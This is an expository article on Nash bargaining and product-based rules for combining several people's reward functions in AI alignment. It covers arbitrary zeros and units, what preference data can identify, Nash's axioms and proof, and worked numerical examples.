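# Nash bargaining and product rules for combining people's reward functions

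## What does it mean to combine reward functions, and which features of their numbers are arbitrary?

Nash bargaining, published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is a method from game theory for choosing a single outcome when several people want different things. It selects the outcome with the largest product of gains, where a person's gain is what the outcome is worth to them minus what they would have had without an agreement. The rule is now also used in artificial intelligence, because one AI system often has to serve many people with a single way of behaving. If each person's wishes are expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome, the designer needs a way to turn several sets of numbers into one decision. The options include multiplying gains, adding the numbers, and looking only at the person who does worst.

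The zero and unit of a reward function are arbitrary, somewhat like those of a temperature scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same weather with different zeros and degree sizes, and nobody would want the decision to wear a coat to depend on which scale is used. But each person's reward function has its own scale, and there is no known way to convert between them.

### Values, policies and three basic rules

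A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, by which a system chooses actions. The value V_i of a policy is person i's expected reward under it, averaged over chance events in the world and any randomness in the policy. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies this set-up to language models. The model responds to a prompt, and each party (an individual or a stakeholder group) has its own reward function for pairs of prompt and response. Each policy therefore has a list of values, one per party.

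The feasible set contains every list of values that some available policy produces. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) work out its geometry for tasks with many steps. They describe a policy by the long-run share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. A person's value is then the sum of these shares, each multiplied by that person's reward for that action in that situation. The possible shares form a polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, so the feasible set is also a polytope. Every weighted average of two feasible lists of values is therefore feasible.

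A policy is Pareto efficient when no other policy is better for someone and worse for no one. This condition removes wasteful policies, but it usually leaves many candidates, and moving from one of them to another helps one person at another's expense. Three rules for making that choice recur throughout the literature:

- The utilitarian rule chooses the policy with the largest sum of values.
- The egalitarian rule chooses the policy whose worst-off person has the highest value.
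- The raw product rule chooses the policy with the largest product of values, taken as they stand.

Zhong and colleagues treat the sum, the product and the minimum as members of one family. Their formula raises each value to a power α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/α. When α = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies as the product does, and as α approaches minus infinity, it becomes the smallest value. The formula requires positive values, so someone has to decide where zero lies before using it.

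### An example with two people

Suppose a system can follow policy A, which gives person 1 a value of 1 and person 2 a value of 0.2, or policy B, which gives them 0 and 1. It can also do nothing, which gives both of them 0. The feasible set is the triangle with corners (1, 0.2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Any policy that sometimes does nothing is wasteful, since doing A on those occasions would help both people. The Pareto efficient policies are therefore the mixtures of A and B. If the system chooses A with probability x and B otherwise, the values are

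V1 = x and V2 = 0.2x + (1 − x) = 1 − 0.8x.

The sum is 1 + 0.2x, which grows with x, so the utilitarian rule always chooses A. The egalitarian rule sets the two values equal, x = 1 − 0.8x, which gives x = 1/1.8, or about 0.556. The raw product, x(1 − 0.8x), is largest at x = 0.625, where its slope, 1 − 1.6x, is zero.

| Rule | x | V1 | V2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
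| Egalitarian (minimum) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 1.111 | 0.309 |
| Raw product | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.3125 |

With these numbers, maximizing the product gives a slightly larger total but a little less equality. This comparison assumes that a reward of 1 means the same thing for both people and that doing nothing is worth 0 to each of them. Whether anyone could establish these facts depends on where the numbers come from.

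### What preferences and behaviour can establish

The numbers in a utility function classically come from choices under risk. Suppose someone likes outcome C best, B less and A least. An analyst sets A at 0 and C at 1, then offers a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If the person is indifferent at p = 0.7, B gets the number 0.7. If the analyst had set A at 20 and C at 50 instead, B would have got 41, and the predictions about which gambles the person accepts would have been the same. In both versions B lies seven tenths of the way from A to C, and the person's choices determine only that proportion. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* the standard result that expected-utility preferences determine a utility function up to a positive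 affine transformation (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant).

Reward functions for tasks with many steps look more flexible, because a designer can move reward around between steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list exactly how flexible they are. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other:

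- Multiply all rewards by a positive number.
- Shift reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. This changes nobody's value.
- Apply potential shaping. Assign a number Φ(s) to every state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Over a whole run, the shaping terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(starting state) remains. The policy doesn't affect where the run starts, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount. The only arbitrary features of policy values are therefore again a multiplier and an added constant. That constant can be large. For example, a bonus of 1 on every step of an endless task is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.99, it adds 100 to every policy's value without changing the preferences between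 policies.

Watching what people do reveals less about their reward functions than asking them about gambles. Alamdari and colleagues point out that someone's optimal policy stays the same under any positive affine transformation of their rewards, so an observer who infers rewards from that policy cannot recover the constant or the unit. Skalse and Abate show that the observer usually cannot recover even the ranking. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that agree on what is best but disagree about the rest. For example, someone who always takes the best of three jobs does not reveal how they would rank the other two.

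### What comparisons can establish

Developers of language models mostly fit reward functions to many pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and marks the better one. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the person prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward function and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the two rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either response. The person picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2.

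The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores which fit the choice probabilities are unique only up to an additive constant. Zhong and colleagues add the same number C0 to every reward, large enough to keep all values positive. As they observe, C0 cancels from every comparison, so comparison data cannot determine it. They also note that different choices of C0 may lead to different welfare-maximising policies.

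Researchers who want a definite zero need an extra assumption or extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume an "outside option" worth 0 to every user. Skalse and colleagues obtain a fixed constant in one of their settings, where people also compare stretches of behaviour with an empty stretch, whose total reward is 0 by definition.

The Bradley-Terry model sets the unit of reward relative to the randomness in a person's choices. A gap of 1 means that anyone chooses the higher-reward option 73% of the time, but it need not mean an equally strong preference in two people. Skalse and colleagues show that, surprisingly, noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones. The choices of someone who never errs reveal only the order of the options, while the error rate of someone who does err also indicates how far apart the options are, provided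 that the analyst has assumed the right model of error.

If two annotators compare the same pair of responses, and one picks the better response 73% of the time and the other 88%, their fitted reward gaps are 1 and 2. The second annotator may care twice as much, or may read more carefully. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives an example of the second interpretation, in which a factor β multiplies the reward difference and represents the annotator's ability.

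Economists who model consumer and travel choices have long debated this point. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that standard logit models, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case, identify only the product of a scale parameter and the strength of a person's tastes. They call attempts to estimate the two separately from choices alone "misguided". Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that some people's choices can look random because they respond strongly to factors the researcher did not record. Their estimated tastes then come out small, although they may care a great deal.

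Xing adds a version that matters for AI systems. Readers may split nearly 50–50 between two responses because the responses are about equally good, or because one is fluent but subtly misleading and readers miss the flaw. The model fits a small reward gap in both cases. If attention is equally limited in every comparison, only the unit of the fitted reward is affected, since it equals the true reward multiplied by the level of attention. If attention varies between comparisons, the fitted reward can also rank items in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three items have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a majority chooses the better item in every pair, but readers notice the gap between the second and third items far more easily than the other gaps. The fitted model then ranks the second item first.

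### Pooling everyone's labels

The common practice of fitting a single reward function to everybody's labels at once still combines people's preferences, only less visibly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function, such a fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative.

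Aouad and colleagues show how the pooled fit treats people who choose consistently. Suppose 70% of users value an option at 1, 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The option wins about 51% of comparisons, so the pooled fit favours it, although its average value is −2.3. Aouad and colleagues object that the fit discounts users who care most strongly "or have the most informed opinion". This leaves the unit ambiguous again, since a large number could reflect either strong feeling or good information. Their average is also meaningful only if a value of 1 means the same for everyone.

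Pooling people's comparisons can also hide a compromise. Zhong and colleagues consider three options worth (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) to two equally large groups. Every pooled comparison splits 50–50, so the pooled data don't distinguish the middle option from the other two. With a separate reward function for each group, maximizing either the product or the minimum of the two rewards selects the middle option from the three.

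### Scale independence and translation independence

If a feature of the numbers is arbitrary, it seems reasonable to ask that the choice of policy not depend on it. A rule has scale independence if multiplying one person's rewards by a positive number does not change the choice. It has translation independence if adding a constant to one person's rewards does not change the choice. Each property also has a weaker "common" form, which considers only cases where everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same number or shifted by the same constant. The common forms would be enough if everyone's rewards were on one shared scale with an unknown unit and zero. The evidence above suggests that each person's rewards have their own unknown unit and zero, so the one-person forms are needed.

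The utilitarian rule has translation independence because adding a constant to one person's rewards changes every policy's total by the same amount. It lacks scale independence, which Alamdari and colleagues regard as a major shortcoming. In the example, doubling person 2's rewards changes the sum to x + 2(1 − 0.8x) = 2 − 0.6x, which falls as x grows. The rule therefore switches from always choosing A to always choosing B, although neither person's preferences have changed.

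Doubling person 2's rewards has the opposite effect under the egalitarian rule. The two values are now equal where x = 2 − 1.6x, so x rises from 0.556 to 0.769. Person 1 benefits because the doubled numbers make person 2 look better off. The rule's choice stays the same if everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same constant, but it can change if only one person's rewards are rescaled or shifted. The raw product has scale independence but not translation independence, and the sum has the reverse. Nash's rule has both because it uses each person's gain over a fallback, and adding a constant to a person's rewards shifts the value of their fallback by the same amount.

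## How does Nash's product rule choose, and why a product?

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and asked how much each of them should expect to gain. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's tastes. In his main example, Bill and Jack barter without money, and each person's goods have these values to the two of them:

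| Good | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | Jack |

The last column shows Nash's solution. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60. The ball is the only item that goes to the person who values it less. If Bill kept it instead of giving it to Jack, Bill's gain would be 14 and Jack's would be 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

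### The problem and the four axioms

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point d, the values the two people get if they do not agree. Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its points, as it does when a system can randomise between policies. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a couple choosing between the park and the movies. They can agree to toss a coin, and each values the toss at the average of the two outings. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edges, and that some agreement makes both people better off than d.

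A bargaining rule picks one point from every such problem. As Kıbrıs explains, it can serve either as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as advice to an arbitrator. The designer of an AI system is in the arbitrator's position. In their modern form, Nash's axioms for such a rule are:

- **Efficiency.** The rule picks a Pareto efficient point.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two people changes neither the feasible set nor d, both get the same value.
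- **Invariance to positive affine transformations.** The rule has both scale independence and translation independence, where rescaling or shifting a person's values also changes their entry in d.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the feasible set shrinks while d stays the same, and the point chosen before is still available, the rule picks it again.

Nash set the value of disagreement at 0 for both people and treated each person's unit as arbitrary, instead of listing invariance as a separate axiom. He proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Among the points that leave nobody below d, that rule picks the one with the largest product (V1 − d1)(V2 − d2).

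### The proof

The earlier example with policies A and B shows how the proof works. Suppose doing nothing is the disagreement point, so d = (0, 0) and gains equal values. As before, the product rule chooses x = 0.625, with gains of 0.625 and 0.5.

1. **Rescale.** Divide person 1's values by 0.625 and person 2's by 0.5, which invariance allows. The product's choice moves to (1, 1), policy A to (1.6, 0.4) and policy B to (0, 2). If d were not zero, we would subtract it first.
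2. **Draw a line through (1, 1).** No feasible point has gains that add up to more than 2. In the example, A and B add up to exactly 2 and doing nothing adds up to 0. In general, suppose that some feasible point (q1, q2) had a sum above 2. Convexity would make it possible to move a small fraction t of the way towards it from (1, 1), where the product would be 1 + t(q1 + q2 − 2) + t²(q1 − 1)(q2 − 1). For small t the last term is negligible, so the product would exceed 1. But 1 is the largest product available, so there is no such point.
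3. **Enclose the set.** The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains the whole feasible set, and swapping the two people does not change it. By symmetry, a rule that satisfies the axioms gives both people the same gain in this triangle. By efficiency, its choice lies on the line, so it must be (1, 1).
4. **Contract.** Now remove the points that were never feasible. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick it again. Undoing the rescaling gives (0.625, 0.5), the product's choice.

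If some feasible points leave a person worse off than d, step 3 needs a larger symmetric set under the same line, for which Nash used a square. The product rule always has a single answer, because if two different points shared the highest product, the point midway between them would have a higher product.

### Why the formula is a product

*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) gives an argument that shows more clearly than the proof where the product comes from. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, efficiency and continuity together imply that the rule always picks the top outcome from one fixed ranking. By scale independence, doubling person 1's gain in every outcome must not change that ranking. Doubling a gain adds log 2 to its logarithm, so the ranking of two outcomes can depend only on the differences between their log gains. The only continuous rankings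 of this kind that favour larger gains are weighted sums of log gains. Symmetry makes the weights equal, and the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product.

*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) gives another reason to use the product when dividing goods that can't be split. An allocation is envy-free up to k goods if nobody would prefer another person's bundle once some k goods were removed from it. Among rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of people's utilities, only the product rule guarantees this. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists several models of step-by-step bargaining where the players are impatient or face a risk that talks will break down, and these also support Nash's solution.

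The logarithmic form, which maximises the sum of log(V_i − d_i), is also easier to compute. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) notes that it makes the problem a convex programme, in which any local optimum is also global.

The logarithm of a gain tends to minus infinity as the gain approaches zero, so the rule avoids leaving anyone with no gain if it can. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example. Two groups share an option that is worse for each group than its own best option, but a learning system has to try the shared option repeatedly to learn this. Group A loses less per trial than group B, so the policy with the smallest total loss gives group A all the trials. Group A then gains nothing compared with learning alone, which makes the sum of logarithms minus infinity, so Nash's rule divides the trials between the groups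 instead.

### Percentage changes and implied weights

Step 2 of the proof leads directly to the proportional reading of the rule. Write g_i for person i's gain at some feasible point and g_i* for their gain at Nash's solution. In the original units, the line in step 2 becomes

g1/g1* + g2/g2* ≤ 2, or equivalently (g1 − g1*)/g1* + (g2 − g2*)/g2* ≤ 0.

If the system moves from Nash's solution to any other feasible point, the percentage changes in people's gains add up to at most zero. Baek and Farias note that this property is often called proportional fairness, which researchers have studied extensively in telecommunications. In the running example, moving from (0.625, 0.5) to policy A raises person 1's gain by 60% and lowers person 2's by 60%. Moving to the egalitarian choice lowers person 1's gain by 11% and raises person 2's by 11%. Doing nothing lowers both gains by 100%.

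Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack the ball because keeping it would raise Bill's gain from 12 to 14, or 17%, but lower Jack's from 5 to 4, or 20%.

The same inequality shows that Nash's solution maximises a weighted sum of values in which person i has the weight 1/(V_i − d_i), calculated at the solution. At x = 0.625 the weights are 1/0.625 = 1.6 and 1/0.5 = 2. The weighted sum is

1.6x + 2(1 − 0.8x) = 2,

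whatever x is. Every mixture of A and B therefore reaches the maximum of 2, and any policy that sometimes does nothing falls short of it. The weights confirm that x = 0.625 is a solution, but someone who had only the weights could not tell it apart from the other mixtures.

The weights matter more in the barter example. Bill's weight is 1/12 and Jack's is 1/5, so a good should go to Jack if its value to him divided by 5 is larger than its value to Bill divided by 12. The ball goes to Jack, with 0.20 for him and 0.17 for Bill, and the box goes to Bill, with 0.33 for him and 0.20 for Jack. Applying this test to all nine goods gives Nash's allocation.

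Nash's rule is thus utilitarian, with weights that it calculates from the problem itself. If someone doubles all of Jack's numbers, his gain doubles and his weight halves, so the rule's choice stays the same. A large weight is therefore no evidence that a person has strong needs or feelings, since it may only mean that their numbers are on a small scale.

### More people and unequal weights

With n people, the rule multiplies n gains. The proof is nearly the same, except that the line becomes the plane on which the rescaled gains add up to n, and the enclosing set must stay the same however we reorder the people. A solution exists and is unique if the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and some policy makes everyone better off than d. If no policy does, every available product is zero, so all the available policies tie.

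*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* also characterises Nash's rule for groups, replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called multilateral stability. Roughly, suppose some people accept what the rule gives them and leave. If the others apply the rule again with the departed people's values held fixed, they should get the same result. The product has this property because the departed people's gains are now constant factors, so they don't affect which option has the largest product.

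Dropping symmetry gives the weighted Nash rules. Kıbrıs describes these as raising each gain to a power p_i before multiplying, where the powers add up to 1 and represent bargaining power. If person 1 has a power of 2/3 and person 2 a power of 1/3, the running example's solution moves from x = 0.625 to x = 0.833, with gains of 0.833 and 0.333. The implied weights become p_i/(V_i − d_i).

Ehud Kalai showed that a weighted problem is equivalent to an unweighted one with more people, as *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* recounts. Here, the powers 2/3 and 1/3 have the same effect as giving person 1 a twin with the same rewards. The chosen x therefore depends on whether a designer counts groups or individuals. If person 1 stands for a group twice as large as person 2's, counting each group once gives x = 0.625, and counting each member gives x = 0.833.

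### When the system cannot randomise

Several of these results fail if the feasible set is not convex. Suppose the system must follow a single policy and can choose A, B or a third policy, C, worth 0.5 to each person. The products are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.25 for C, so the product rule chooses C. Moving from C to A would raise person 1's gain by 100% and lower person 2's by 60%, so the percentage changes add up to more than zero. C also never has the highest weighted sum when both weights are positive. An even mixture of A and B would give (0.5, 0.6), which has a higher weighted sum than C, so A or B must too.

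The product rule can also produce ties. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players can coordinate on payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), and get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Maximising the sum selects (4, 1), while maximising the minimum selects (2, 2). Both products are 4, so without randomisation the product rule doesn't decide between them. If the players use a shared fair coin to choose, their expected payoffs are (3, 1.5), and the product of 4.5 is the highest that any mixture of the two outcomes can give.

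Symmetry and efficiency can contradict each other. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers a set of three points: (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Swapping the two people does not change the set, so symmetry requires equal payoffs. The only point with equal payoffs is (0, 0), which is worse for both people than either of the other points. For such sets, Peitler lets the rule select several points at once and requires only that the set of selected points be symmetric.

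Peitler also objects to how Nash's rule uses randomisation. If an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, Nash's rule recommends tossing a coin and ranks the toss strictly above giving the item to either person. An arbitrator who maximises expected utility can't have this preference, because the utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't exceed both. Others think fairness requires equal chances and accept the conflict with expected utility. Peitler replies that coin tosses appeal to us partly for other reasons, because people care about procedure, a coin is a natural way to break ties, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. The objection is strongest for one-off decisions, since a system that repeats a task many times can alternate between the two people so that both receive something.

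### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most contested of the four axioms. Take the symmetric triangle from the proof, where Nash's rule picks (1, 1), and remove every point that gives person 1 more than 1. Nash's rule still picks (1, 1), which now gives person 1 the most they can get and person 2 half of the 2 they could get. When a change hurts one person's prospects, the economist William Thomson asks, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" (quoted by Nakada and Nakamura). In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a different set of axioms and a rule that responds to each person's best attainable gain.

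Nash argued that if two people consider a point in a large set fair, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside a smaller set that contains it. They would then be choosing from the smaller set, and their choice should stay the same. This seems convincing when the two people choose the restriction themselves, but less so when circumstances remove one person's best options, because those options may have been part of what made the original compromise fair. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence", which does not assume that the lost options are irrelevant.

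The blog post *independence and implementation* (2011) attributes a more practical reply to Nash. People usually lack information about which alternatives are available, and a proposed compromise competes only with others fairly similar to it. The mathematics supports this reply when the feasible set is convex. If the percentage changes from moving to a distant policy add up to more than zero, the changes from a small step towards it do too, so it is enough to compare a solution with its neighbours. This is an advantage for AI systems, because no developer can list everything a large model could do. The reply does not answer Thomson's question about fairness when everyone knows exactly which options have disappeared.

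### Weaker axioms

Nakada and Nakamura split the contested axiom into two parts, using a version that allows a rule to select several outcomes. Most critics attack the first part, which requires a selected outcome to stay selected when other outcomes are removed. Nakada and Nakamura question the second, which requires that when outcomes are added, the previously selected ones must either all stay selected or all be dropped. Suppose a rule selects both an equal outcome E and an unequal outcome U with a much higher total, because it has no clear way to compare them. Then a new outcome becomes available that is better than E for everyone but still hard to compare with U. It seems reasonable to keep U, add the new outcome and drop E, but the second part forbids this.

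Weakening it leads to coarse Nash solutions, which reject an outcome only if another is better by a clear enough margin. One version rejects an outcome if an alternative is better for everyone or has a product larger by more than a set ratio. With a margin of 5% in the running example, this version keeps every mixture with x between about 0.49 and 0.76, including the egalitarian choice at 0.556. If the standard of comparison treats people symmetrically, a coarse solution always keeps Nash's own choice. At the permissive extreme, a rule rejects an outcome only if an alternative is better for everyone. Coarse solutions suit cases where a designer does not trust small differences in the product, but the designer then needs another way to make the final choice.

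*Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality* (Nakamura, 2023) keeps the contested axiom and drops efficiency, since real negotiators sometimes reach wasteful agreements. The other three axioms already rule out most of these. Suppose a rule picked (0.5, 0.5) in the symmetric triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle shrinks by 10%, (0.5, 0.5) is still available, so the rule must pick it again, but invariance requires the choice to shrink to (0.45, 0.45). The same contradiction arises for every point on the diagonal strictly between disagreement and the efficient line. Nakamura adds two mild conditions to exclude the remaining possibilities, such as a rule that always picks disagreement. Small changes in the problem must not cause large jumps in the outcome, and at least one person must gain something in at least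 one problem. Only Nash's rule satisfies all of these conditions, so efficiency follows without being assumed.

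## Why does rescaling a reward leave the product's choice alone while shifting it does not?

A factor comes out of a product, but a constant does not. If all of person 1's values double, every policy's product doubles too, so the policy with the largest product stays the same. If person 1's values all rise by a constant c, the product becomes

(V1 + c)V2 = V1V2 + cV2.

The extra term, cV2, differs from policy to policy. When c is positive, the term is largest for the policies that suit person 2 best, so the policy that maximises the raw product moves towards what person 2 wants.

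### Rescaling

In the running example, V1 = x and V2 = 1 − 0.8x, where x is the probability of choosing policy A. Multiplying V2 by 10 changes the raw product from x(1 − 0.8x) to 10x(1 − 0.8x), which still peaks at x = 0.625. The sum becomes 10 − 7x, so the utilitarian rule switches from A to B, as it already did when V2 was doubled.

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, gives an example with more people. A manager divides the day between five radio stations in a shared room, and each person likes exactly one station. If person i gets u_i from a full day of their favourite station, and it plays for a share x_k of the day, their value is u_i times x_k. The logarithm of everyone's product is then

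(sum of log u_i) + (sum of n_k log x_k),

where n_k is the number of people who like station k. The manager can't affect the first part, so the u_i drop out, and the best share for each station is its share of the fans. Under the utilitarian rule, a station with a few very enthusiastic fans can end up playing all day.

Rescaling can also change how efficient a system appears to be. The price of anarchy measures what a group loses when its members act selfishly. It is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own action. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) describes a two-player game where this ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, if welfare is the sum of payoffs. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 leaves both players' incentives unchanged, but the ratio becomes 13/8,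 or 1.625. If welfare is the product of gains over a baseline, the ratio is 9/4 in both cases, because the factor of 3 cancels.

### Shifting one person's values

Adding c to person 1's values changes the raw product to (x + c)(1 − 0.8x). Its slope is 1 − 1.6x − 0.8c, which is zero at

x = 0.625 − c/2.

| Constant added to person 1 | x | V1 without the constant | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
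| 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.7 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a positive constant to person 1's values therefore leaves person 1 with less, because the product responds to percentage changes. An improvement of 0.1 is 20% for someone at 0.5 but only 10% for someone at 1, so it counts for less when the person's values are higher. With any number of people, as long as all values are positive, adding a positive constant to one person's values never makes the raw product choose a policy that this person likes better.

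A constant this large is easy to add by accident. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.0125 per step adds 1.25 to every policy's value. The raw product then always chooses B, which is worth nothing to person 1.

Moulin shows that the problem also arises when everyone agrees on the units. A town lies along a road of length 1 and has to choose a site for a facility that everyone wants nearby. The natural value of a site to each person is minus its distance from their home, and Moulin considers two ways to make these values positive. One subtracts the distance from 1, and the other subtracts it from the greatest distance the facility could be from that person's home.

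Suppose one resident lives at 0 and another at 0.5. For a site y between them, the first method gives the product (1 − y)(0.5 + y), which is largest at y = 0.25, halfway between the two homes. The second gives (1 − y)y, which is largest at y = 0.5, the second resident's home. Each resident's preferences are the same in both calculations. The second resident can never be more than 0.5 away from the facility, so the second method gives them smaller numbers, and each step towards their home is a larger percentage gain. The total distance is the same for every site between the two homes, so adding the rewards instead of multiplying them gives a tie between these sites wherever the zeros lie.

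### Shifting everyone by the same constant

If both people's values rise by the same constant C, the raw product is largest at

x = 0.625 + 0.125C.

| Constant added to both people | x | V1 without the constant | V2 without the constant | Same choice as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | Egalitarian rule |
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | Raw product |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.4 | None of the three |
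| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Utilitarian rule |

In the table, the rule chooses only among policies that leave nobody's shifted value below zero. At C = −0.556, only the egalitarian policy is left. With more people too, as the common zero rises towards the highest level that everyone can reach together, eventually only the egalitarian policies remain.

In the other direction, multiplying out the brackets shows why the sum takes over:

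(V1 + C)(V2 + C) = C² + C(V1 + V2) + V1V2.

Adding a constant C to both people's values turns the product V1V2 into V1V2 + C(V1 + V2) + C². The C² term is the same for every policy. As C grows, C(V1 + V2) outweighs V1V2, which eventually matters only for breaking near-ties. With n people, the log of the product is the sum of the terms log(V_i + C), and each term is close to log C + V_i/C when C is much larger than the values. The total is then close to n log C plus the sum of the values divided by C, so the ranking by product approaches the ranking by sum.

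Adding large constants that differ between people acts like weighting their values. If person 1's values rise by 200 and person 2's by 100, the same improvement is half as large in percentage terms for person 1 as for person 2. The raw product then behaves almost like the weighted sum 0.5V1 + V2 = 1 − 0.3x, and it always chooses B.

A designer can therefore get egalitarian, utilitarian or intermediate behaviour from the raw product by changing only the constant C. That would be harmless if people chose C for this purpose, but they usually add it to keep the numbers positive. When a system learns rewards from comparisons, the data don't determine C.

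### Values below zero

When some values are negative, the raw product can favor a policy that is worse for everyone. Giving two people −3 each yields a product of 9, while giving them −1 each yields only 1. With three people, the values −3, −3 and 1 also yield 9, which is higher than the 8 from giving everyone 2. If only person 1's value is negative, every improvement for person 2 lowers the product.

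In the running example, adding a constant C to each person's reward makes doing nothing worth C to each of them, so its product is C². When C is below about −0.28, C² is larger than the product of any mixture of A and B, so maximizing the raw product selects doing nothing. Nash's rule avoids this because it allows only points that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

A scale-independent ranking can be extended to negative values, but it then treats them differently from positive ones. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a value's sign, so the ranking can use a different formula for each combination of signs. If both values are negative, it can place smaller products higher, which puts (−1, −1) above (−3, −3). If only person 2's value is negative, it can use person 1's value divided by the absolute value of person 2's.

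Such a ranking can't let a large gain for one person make up for pushing the other below zero. Suppose it put (10, −1) above (1, 1). Multiplying everything by 100 would then put (1000, −100) above (100, 100). But (1000, −100) ties with (10, −1) because they have the same ratio, so (10, −1) would have to rank above (100, 100), even though both people prefer (100, 100). To avoid this, the ranking must put every pair of positive values above every pair with one negative value. It must rank (0.001, 0.001) above (1,000,000, −0.001), for example, so a small error in the position of someone's zero can have a very large effect.

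### Nash's solution and the ranking by raw product

Nash's solution does not depend on where people's utilities have their zeros, but the raw product, which multiplies the utilities themselves, does. These two facts are often stated in a way that seems contradictory, because the raw product is sometimes also called the Nash product. For example, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) says that the Nash product depends on the zeros, but defines it as the raw product.

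Under Nash's rule, the disagreement point shifts along with the rewards, so the constant cancels:

(V1 + c) − (d1 + c) = V1 − d1.

In the running example, the choice therefore stays at x = 0.625.

A ranking by raw product measures rewards from a fixed zero instead of a disagreement point that shifts with them. Adding c to person 1's reward therefore has the same effect as claiming that their fallback is c worse than it is. Under Nash's rule, a worse fallback weakens a person's bargaining position and they get less, which is why x falls to 0.625 − c/2. Developers who believe they are using Nash's rule can make the same mistake if they record the fallback as a fixed number and later adjust the reward function without updating the fallback.

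### What each kind of independence implies

Moulin considers formulas that combine a list of utilities into a single measure of welfare and treat people symmetrically. He reports that the sum is the only one whose ranking of outcomes does not depend on where each person's zero is set, and that, when utilities are positive, the product is the only one whose ranking does not depend on each person's scale.

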